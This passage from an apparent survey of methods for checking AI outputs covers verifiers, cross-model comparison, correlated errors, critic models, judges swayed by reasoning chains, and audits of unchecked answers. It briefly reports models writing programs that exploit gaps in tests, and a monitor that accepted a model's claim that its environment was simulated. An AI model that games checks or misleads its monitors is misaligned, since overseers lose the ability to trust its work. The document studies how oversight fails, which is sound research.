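The expression in square brackets is the chance that the system returns anything. Dividing by it gives the share of returned answers that are right, $ps/A$. This share doesn't depend on $K$, so making more attempts raises the chance that the user gets an answer without changing the chance that a returned answer is right.

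With $p = 0.1$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$, the verifier accepts a right answer on 9.5% of attempts and a wrong one on 18%.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer (%) | Returns a wrong answer (%) | Returns nothing (%) | Share of returned answers that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 72.5 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 27.6 | 52.3 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| 20 | 34.5 | 65.3 | 0.2 | 34.5 |
| No limit | 34.5 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |

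A second model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt, without a verifier, would beat this system at any budget. The verifier's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2% for 90% of the returned answers to be right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit in practice with models that are now old. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of short programming tasks as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

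Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Their result could arise without this difference, because under the acceptance formula a lower $p$ makes accepted answers less reliable even when $f$ is the same for every model. They also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests on those tasks would raise the limit considerably.

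The right number of attempts also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, each attempt in the example above gains an average of 0.095 points from right answers and loses 0.18 from wrong ones, so it is best not to use the system. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned penalties to faulty programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero, even if computing was free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and programs that pass the tests on harder tasks are more likely to be wrong.

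The derivation assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true of self-consistent errors. An ordinary test gives the same result each time it runs on the same program. If the tests catch the repeated error, the system rejects every attempt and returns nothing; otherwise, it accepts the first attempt. For example, if a model always writes a median function that returns the middle element of the sorted list, the function will pass tests that use only lists of odd length, and further attempts won't reveal the fault.

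## Using another model as the checker

No test or proof can settle whether a summary of a contract is fair or whether a diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms, so developers often ask a second language model to judge such answers. In one design, called *comparison*, the second model answers the question without seeing the first answer, and the system raises a warning if the two answers differ. In the other, the second model is a *critic* that reads the first answer, and sometimes the reasoning behind it, and looks for mistakes.

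Comparing two models' separate answers prevents the first answer from influencing the second, but it works best when a question has only one right answer. A critic model can check an essay or a long program, where two good answers might share few lines, but the text it reads may mislead it. Both methods fail when the second model shares the first one's mistake.

### What independence is worth

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 20% of the 200 questions the first got wrong, or 40. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the second might be wrong on 60% of those 200, or 120.

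Comparison still catches some of these. If a treaty dates from 1914 and the models answer 1912 and 1913, both are wrong but the disagreement raises a warning. Only identical wrong answers escape. Let $o$ be the share of the first model's errors on which the second model is also wrong, and $m$ the share of those joint errors on which the wrong answers match. The false acceptance rate of the comparison is then

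$$f = o\,m.$$

| Errors the second model also gets wrong | Wrong answers that match | Errors that escape | Right answers flagged | Accepted answers that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | half | 20 | 160 | 97.0 |
| 120 | half | 60 | 80 | 92.3 |
| 120 | all | 120 | 80 | 85.7 |

If the two models give the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both get wrong, the overlap triples the number of undetected errors, from 20 to 60. It also halves false alarms, because the second model makes fewer mistakes on questions that the first model got right. The models agree on 78% of questions instead of 66%, so a developer who watched only the agreement rate might think the system had improved.

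The last row of the table covers yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 such questions about the features of writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of them, so comparing their answers could not have flagged those errors.

### Measuring disagreement

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn comparison into a score. They sample answers from the model under test, called the target, and from several other models. A similarity function then scores each pair of answers by how close they are in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings. From these scores they calculate

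$$\text{AU} = 1 - \text{average similarity among the target's own answers},$$

$$\text{TU} = 1 - \text{average similarity between the target's answers and the others'},$$

$$\text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}.$$

AU, *aleatoric uncertainty*, measures the target's own inconsistency. EU, *epistemic uncertainty*, is the additional disagreement with other models, and TU is the total.

Suppose the target always answers 1912, one of four other models also always answers 1912, and the other three always answer 1913. If similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, AU is 0 and TU is 0.75. Sampling the target repeatedly would give no warning here, but comparing it with the other models does. Now suppose the target answers 1912 seven times in ten, 1913 twice and 1921 once, while every other model always answers 1912. AU is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, but TU is only 0.30. Because the other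 models all answer 1912, TU makes the target's answers look safer than AU does.

Hamidieh and colleagues describe total uncertainty (TU) as the sum of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU). But AU cancels out, leaving only the average dissimilarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers. The target's inconsistency still affects TU, because answers that vary can't all match a fixed answer from another model.

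They tested this on ten tasks, including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation, using five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google, IBM, Meta and Mistral. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from the target alone with two from each of the five models. Averaged over the five targets, TU had a higher AUROC than AU on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA (questions asked in a conversation) and 0.13 on translation from German. With Mistral 7B as the target, TU averaged 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods, which included semantic entropy and P(True).

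Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the target model's responses hardly varied, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is the most relevant result for self-consistent errors. The method also raised AUROC on SimpleQA for two older commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is not far above chance.

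The gains look smaller when a system uses the score to withhold answers. When it withheld the 20% of answers with the highest scores, switching from AU to TU raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues think TU helps less on TruthfulQA because its questions have several valid answers. Misconceptions shared by the five models would also make TU less helpful.

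The method is weaker on open-ended tasks, because it relies on right answers resembling one another and wrong ones differing. Two good summaries of a news story can stress different facts, and the score counts this as disagreement. The score also rises when only the target model answers correctly, because the other models' wrong answers differ from the right one. Across the question sets, EU worked better where the models tended to get the same questions right (this overlap had a correlation of 0.72 with AUROC) and worse where the best model varied a lot from question to question.

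The second model's knowledge matters too. When the researchers paired Mistral 7B with one other model at a time, even a model less than half its size improved on AU. On TriviaQA, though, larger models helped more. The cross-model probe of Tan, Sun and colleagues benefited similarly from size.

Hamidieh told MIT News (*A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*) that her team had tried many complex ways of choosing the other models, but that simply taking them from different companies worked best. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the models' errors will be independent.

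### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured $m$ directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm, compared with the 12.7% and 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. If $o$ were also 60%, a comparison between two typical Helm models would accept 36% of the first model's errors.

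Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74% of their joint errors. A stronger second model is wrong less often, which lowers $o$, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to give the same wrong answer as the first, which raises $m$.

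Part of this agreement comes from the tests rather than from shared training. People who write multiple-choice questions make some wrong options tempting, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Faulty answer keys could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, because they account for a larger share of a good model's remaining "errors". They may also inflate counts of self-consistent errors.

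Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. If $c_\text{obs}$ is how often two models agree and $c_\text{exp}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, then

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_\text{obs} - c_\text{exp}}{1 - c_\text{exp}}.$$

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models give each option, but the idea is the same with single answers. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

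Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both of their question sets, especially in models tuned to follow instructions. It rose only slightly with question difficulty, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend.

However, CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. The 0.42 in the example could come from two models that get the same 80% of questions right and never give the same wrong answer, in which case comparison would catch every error. A rise in CAPA therefore doesn't by itself show that comparison is getting weaker. The matching rates from Kim and colleagues are better evidence of that.

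Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another without an answer key. Suppose the judge marks an answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. The grade then differs from the true accuracy by

$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

A model weaker than the judge is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so the first term tends to dominate and the grade is too high. For a stronger model, the second term dominates and the grade is too low. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with each judge they tried. This is a serious problem when checking the strongest model available, since a weaker judge will reject some right answers because it couldn't have produced them itself.

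Goel and colleagues found a related bias in judges that read free-text answers. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Judges generally gave higher marks to models with higher CAPA relative to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65).

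A more recent test suggests the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote could explain that gap on their own, so the 87% agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence of shared errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but with 15 models, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

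### Multiple choice and free text

A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so even random guesses often match. Without options, a model that doesn't know the year of a treaty could name any of dozens of years, so accidental matches become rare. If $o$ stays at 60%, lowering $m$ from 60% to 20% would cut the false acceptance rate from 36% to 12%.

Models could also agree because they tend to pick the same answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested this in 24 models by rotating the answer options. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a letter preference, but it depended on a single small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement for most models.

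Two models that share a misconception, such as a false date, will both repeat it whether the question is multiple-choice or free-text. Format therefore mainly affects errors that come from guessing. Questions answered from memory may also produce less overlap in errors than questions that invite one particular mistake. The 9.6% overlap in self-consistent errors that Tan, Sun and colleagues found on free-text questions is low partly because the second model answered some of the questions correctly.

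*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities, with no answer options to choose from. Their errors on the same questions correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers made little difference, so faulty references do not explain most of the correlation. When several models all overestimate a quantity, their average is also too high. Comparing two models' estimates might still reveal a problem if one is ten times the true value and the other fifty times.

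Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This figure is hard to interpret because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

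The best way to measure the effect of format would be to give the same models the same questions as both multiple choice and free text, then count identical wrong answers. Goel and colleagues asked their questions in both formats but calculated CAPA only from the multiple-choice answers, because methods for comparing free text are still unreliable. Checking for errors by comparing two models' free-text answers has the same problem, as does semantic entropy, and each mistake in matching meanings either hides an error or raises a false alarm.

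### Models as critics

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code based on GPT-4 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To make the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to reward the critic for the kind of critique that the contractors ranked highly.

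CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints than the humans did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People who worked from CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and they made fewer false reports because they could delete bad comments.

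McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave such low ratings 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because the 24% includes only answers the critic had flagged.

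By late 2026, the best models are excellent at checking work on some well-defined tasks. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, such as the settings for a radiotherapy machine. Each model checked a colleague's calculations, half of which were correct and half of which contained one planted error. In one version of the test the model saw the full working, and in the other it saw only the final result. In both versions, five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations.

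Most of the planted errors were large, which made the task easier. Nusrat estimates that a checker could catch 37% of them, with 5% false alarms, without doing any calculation. Real errors are also much rarer than in the test, where one calculation in two was wrong. If 10 of 1,000 calculations are wrong, a checker with the rates reported earlier catches nearly all 10 but may also flag about 40 correct ones, so only about one alarm in five is real. For weaker models that saw only the result, Nusrat estimates that at most 9% of alarms would be real.

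Critics are worse at catching omissions than other faults. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on finding omitted steps in chains of reasoning, under varied instructions. The last column below, calculated from the other two columns, shows how much a model's acceptance multiplies the odds that the reasoning is sound.

| Instructions to the critic | Omissions caught (%) | Sound reasoning flagged (%) | Effect of acceptance on the odds |
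|---|---|---|---|
| General request to check | 31 | 20 | ×1.2 |
| List of possible error types | 79 | 20 | ×3.8 |
| Look for omissions | 90 | 50 | ×5.0 |

When the request was general, the critic's approval was almost useless as evidence that the reasoning had no omissions. Listing the possible error types helped a great deal without adding false alarms. A critic told to look specifically for omissions caught a few more, but it also flagged half of the sound reasoning. The wording made little difference for contradictions and invented facts.

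An ordinary request for a review may be the least effective way to get a model to find errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed scientific manuscripts that contained 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors on average, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the content. With the ordinary request, neither model caught any of the errors in which the text reversed the direction of a trend.

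### When the explanation misleads the checker

Giving a critic the first model's reasoning provides more to check, but it can also pass on a mistaken premise. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example about the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The first model placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned its way to "Amanda Kessel", with a plausible account of how she knew the band. The right answer was Lisa Stelly. A critic that only checks whether each sentence fits the one before it will find little wrong, because the rest of the story is consistent with the mistaken beginning.

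Tu and colleagues had several models judge 500 answers by Qwen3 8B to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with and without the reasoning. Of these answers, 23.2% were right. Tu and colleagues report their figures as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%), without reasoning | With reasoning | Right answers rejected (%), without reasoning | With reasoning |
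|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

Reading the reasoning made Qwen3 8B accept nearly everything. Of the answers it accepted, 25% were right, barely more than the 23% before any check. The reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 find errors, and the share of right answers among those it accepted rose from 49% to 69%. But Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers, perhaps because a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

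Seeing the reasoning also affected strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's wrong answers came with more convincing explanations. They also inserted true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3 8B's reasoning. Adding four at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed, so the judges were responding partly to how smoothly the text read. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

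A checker that sees the first model's work can still catch its errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models reviewed work alongside increasingly detailed records of how it was produced, and they caught more than 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. Longer records raised the rate of false alarms on good work by 21 percentage points, though not in the Opus models used as controls. Each error broke a single stated requirement, and the reviewers could always see the evidence against it, so they could reject the work without questioning its premises. That is harder when the only evidence comes from the model that made the mistake. In a 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that a monitor would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

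A critic can accept a mistake that it would usually avoid in its own work. Nusrat ran a further test on 20 calculations in which the colleague had left out a correction for the way radiation weakens with distance. Three of the best models caught the omission in every worksheet, but three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20. GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker three, applied the correction in 17 of the 20 when it did the calculations itself.

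Hiding the working still lets some errors through. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the colleague's final result, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong ones, although it had applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. It may not have repeated the full calculation when it only had to give a verdict. For questions with a definite answer, it is safer to have the second model solve the problem without seeing the colleague's result and let an ordinary program compare the two numbers. If Opus 5.5's own calculations were otherwise correct, this would have flagged all 20 wrong results.

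## Choosing what to check and estimating what was missed

A program can test a line of code in seconds, but a doctor may need half an hour to check one diagnosis. Many systems therefore have people check only the answers the model is less confident about. This saves most of the work but misses the errors the model makes confidently.

### Selective answering

In *selective answering*, a system releases the answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a checker. Here, *coverage* means the share of answers the system releases, not the share a verifier can check. *Risk* is the share of released answers that are wrong. A *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The ten answers from the calibration example give three points on such a curve.

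| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 1 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 100 | 30 |

If confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, risk would stay at 0 up to 70% coverage and then climb to 30% at full coverage. With a random ranking, risk would average 30% at every coverage level. In the table, the strictest threshold gives a higher risk than the middle one because the confident error is among the first answers released.

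Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Its confidence is above 0.9 for 700 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, and someone checks only the other 300. Even a perfect checker finds only 40 errors, because the other 60 are among the answers nobody checks.

Real models can make most of their errors confidently. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three open models about 6,100 questions on company accounts from the FinQA dataset. He then drew eight more answers to every question a model got wrong and to a random sample of those it got right. An answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with it. By the reported counts, confident errors made up 62% of all errors for Qwen3 8B, 44% for Gemma 2 9B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. A reviewer who checked only the questions whose answers varied would have missed all of these confident errors.

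### Spending a limited review budget

Wang also measured how many errors a reviewer would catch by checking 20% of the answers, selected by different rankings. One ranking used P(True), the model's own verdict on its answer, and another used a probe on the model's activations. Random selection would catch about 20% of the errors in every column.

| Model | All errors caught (%), by P(True) | By probe | Confident errors caught (%), by P(True) | By probe |
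|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 37 | 45 | 23 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 44 | 22 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 38 | 7 | 26 |

Checking the least confident answers first finds clearly more errors overall than checking answers at random. It finds barely more of the confident errors for two models, and far fewer for Llama, because nearly all the answers the reviewer checks are ones the model gave with low confidence.

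The probe is better but harder to use. It needs access to the activations and a large set of graded answers to similar questions. When Wang moved it to a second set of financial questions, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it typically did worse than the model's own output signals. A probe on a network with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.63, so part of the score comes from surface features of the text.

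Confidence also predicts errors better on some sets of questions than on others. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a small model's error rate fell clearly as its confidence rose on two sets of questions. On a third, MMLU-ProX-Lite, the error rate stayed high and fairly flat, so low confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Another approach is to consider the stakes when choosing which answers to check. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and an error would cause a loss $L$, releasing it unchecked has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. For a drug dose with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 1,000 if wrong, the expected loss is 50. For a trivia answer with a confidence of 0.5 and a loss of 1 if wrong, it is 0.5. The dose should therefore take priority for checking, even though the model's confidence in it is much higher. Overconfidence still makes the expected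 loss look too small, but if $L is large enough, a confident answer will be sent to a reviewer anyway.

A model's confidence in an answer can't substitute for an estimate of how serious an error would be. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on medical triage. The worst errors placed patients recorded at one of the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct predictions, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were exceptions, with lower confidence in the severe errors.

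In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked answers for review by multiplying the estimated risk by the severity of the error and by how easily a reviewer could repair it. They used 720 answers, introduced errors into half of them, and allowed 144 reviews. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unchecked. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% and the combined score left 60.0%, the lowest possible with so few reviews. But the combined score caught about 102 errors that the available evidence was enough to correct, compared with 43 for risk alone.

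However, the combined score left more severe errors in place, because ease of repair outweighed severity. In one run it caught nearly all the altered numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The researchers set the severity weights themselves, by error type, so the test can't show how well anyone would judge the stakes of real answers.

Routing by unfamiliar topic uses the question rather than the model's confidence to decide what to check. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. He scored each passage for novelty before translation. A passage scored high if it had rare words and letter sequences, few stock phrases and few close parallels elsewhere in the canon.

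Reviewing the most novel 20% would catch an estimated 48.7% of major errors, compared with 40.9% for ranking by disagreement with the other two models' translations. A weighted combination caught 60.6%, or an average of 54.9% on passages not used to choose the weights. Even then, only about 9% of the reviewed translations had a major error, so the reviewer would spend most of their time on translations without one. A panel of three stronger models, which could see a published human translation, decided what counted as an error. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, judged a separate sample of 500.

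These studies used different tasks, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Together they suggest that combining several weak signals of different kinds is safer than relying on the model's confidence alone. They also suggest that any ranking will leave some errors among the outputs that aren't checked. Among the fifth of the Pali translations rated safest by an initial risk score, 1.8% had a major error, compared with an estimated 2.9% overall.

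### Errors that leave no record

In the example with 1,000 answers, the checker's log records 300 checks and 40 errors. The operator might report an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 10%. The log would be the same whether the 700 unchecked answers were all right or all wrong. This is an *identification problem* because the recorded data fit very different error rates, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

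Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that when people screen documents, for instance when lawyers search a company's files, no procedure that labels only the documents the search returned can put a useful limit on how many relevant ones it missed. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers outside the checked set. To limit how many there could be, someone has to look at answers that nothing flagged or make assumptions about them.

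They also prove that the number of checks needed grows with the ratio of unchecked items to the number of misses one wants to rule out, even if the auditor chooses each item based on the previous ones. With 10,000 unchecked answers, an auditor who finds no errors in a random sample needs to have checked about 295 answers to rule out 100 or more errors with 95% confidence, and about 2,590 to rule out 10 or more.

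### Auditing accepted answers at random

The most direct way to estimate the remainder is to draw a random sample of accepted answers and check them thoroughly. If a share $r$ of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that $n$ of them, drawn at random, are all right is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

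If a sample of 300 answers contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers would be less than one in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 items with no errors, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms by detectors of AI-written text.

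Small audits are much better at exposing a serious problem than at ruling out a rare one. In the earlier example, 60 of the 700 unchecked answers are wrong. An audit of 100 would find about nine errors on average and would almost always find at least one. Finding nine would put the error rate between about 4% and 16%, or 29 to 115 errors among the 700. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the confident answers were not safe.

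The calculation assumes that the draws are random and independent, and that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Three hundred answers to slight variations of 30 questions carry less information than answers to 300 unrelated questions. An auditor who keeps sampling until the numbers look good needs a different formula. The result applies only to the pool of answers that was sampled, so a new model or a new group of users needs a new audit.

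Checking hard cases helps developers find faults, but the error rate in those cases differs from the overall rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audited an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported assertions. In one condition, 67% of its flags were correct in a sample of hard cases, compared with 23 of 24 (96%) in a representative sample.

A compromise is to sample at random within each level of risk and weight each level's results by its size. Metzger checked 500 translations from each of six levels, which was all of those in the riskiest level, and estimated that the full set of 46,479 translations contained 1,363 major errors. The estimate includes errors in the levels that a reviewer with a limited budget would never reach.

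Random audits can also uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. An audit in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found a group of failures among unusually long answers. Of 572 audited answers, 32 were exactly 1,024 tokens long, presumably because the software had cut them off there. Once the researchers knew about the problem, a simple length rule identified almost all of these answers.

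The weakest assumption is that the auditor recognises every error they see. If the auditor misses half of them at random, finding no errors in a sample of 300 answers only puts the error rate below about 2%. If the auditor shares the model's misconception, they will miss the resulting errors however large the sample is. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), a study of choosing between models, similarly notes that random evidence fills the gaps left by selective routing but does not remove the evaluator's own error.

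### Comparing what two checkers find

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying this method, called *capture-recapture*, to software inspections, where two reviewers look for defects in the same document.

Suppose checker A finds 40 errors, checker B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40 errors, or 60%. If B finds errors on A's list as easily as any others, B found 60% of all errors, and the total must be 30/0.6 = 50. In general,

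$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each checker found and $m$ is the overlap. Together the two found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so they missed about 4. Neither checker needs to know the total in advance.

The formula assumes that the checkers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. The table shows what happens when that isn't true. In the last row, each checker independently finds 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones.

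| Errors present | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, equally easy to find | 40 | 30 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| The same 50, plus 30 that neither can recognise | 40 | 30 | 24 | 4 | 34 |
| 50 easy and 50 hard | 40 | 40 | 25 | 9 | 45 |

Shared blind spots, as in the second row, don't change the counts, so they can't be detected from the data. This makes it risky to pair two language models, because their errors tend to overlap. In the last row, the checkers need not share any false belief. Both find mostly easy errors, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimated total is too low.

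Some versions of the method allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) compares models in which bugs vary in how easy they are to find, testers vary in skill, or both. These models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. No version can count errors that every checker is certain to miss.

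The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the checkers' lists hardly overlap because one looks only at figures and the other only at citations, or when each checker raises different false alarms. Very small counts can make the estimate meaningless. In *Context Engineering*, one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none. A formula corrected for small samples, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, then gives a total of 12. This implies that no defects remain, even though a reviewer who found nothing provides no evidence about what the other one missed.

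### Planting known errors

An evaluator can also insert known errors among the answers and count how many the checker finds. Suppose the checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, along with 32 natural errors. If it catches natural errors at the same rate, there are 32/0.8 = 40 of them and it missed 8. If it catches only 40% of natural errors, there are 80 and it missed 48.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) corrects for a detector's errors to estimate how much material models invent in 30 languages. It multiplies the number of words or word pieces the detector flags by the share of flags that are correct, then divides by the share of invented material the detector finds. Both shares come from labelled test data, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those data resemble ordinary use.

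Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The person planting an error usually starts from a correct answer and changes a detail, so the surrounding text contradicts the error. A model that makes a mistake early on tends to build the rest of its answer around it. People also plant errors they are sure are wrong, which a checker is likely to recognise too, whereas natural errors often come from gaps in knowledge that a similar checker shares. Tsui found that models corrected many inserted errors but caught few of the mistakes other models had made naturally.

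In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) separate tests of error detection by whether the errors come from a model's ordinary output, from output that researchers deliberately steered towards mistakes, or from artificial construction. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test, so it doesn't carry over to a test with a different mix of errors.

Careful design can narrow the gap. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) used a language model to generate errors in four clean data tables, and three detection programs scored about as well on these errors as on real ones. But resembling real errors isn't always enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), artificial multiplication errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made naturally, yet training on them did not produce self-correction.

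Planted errors can also be hard to catch. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of facts extracted from published sources and asked a model to review it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped between rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced contents.

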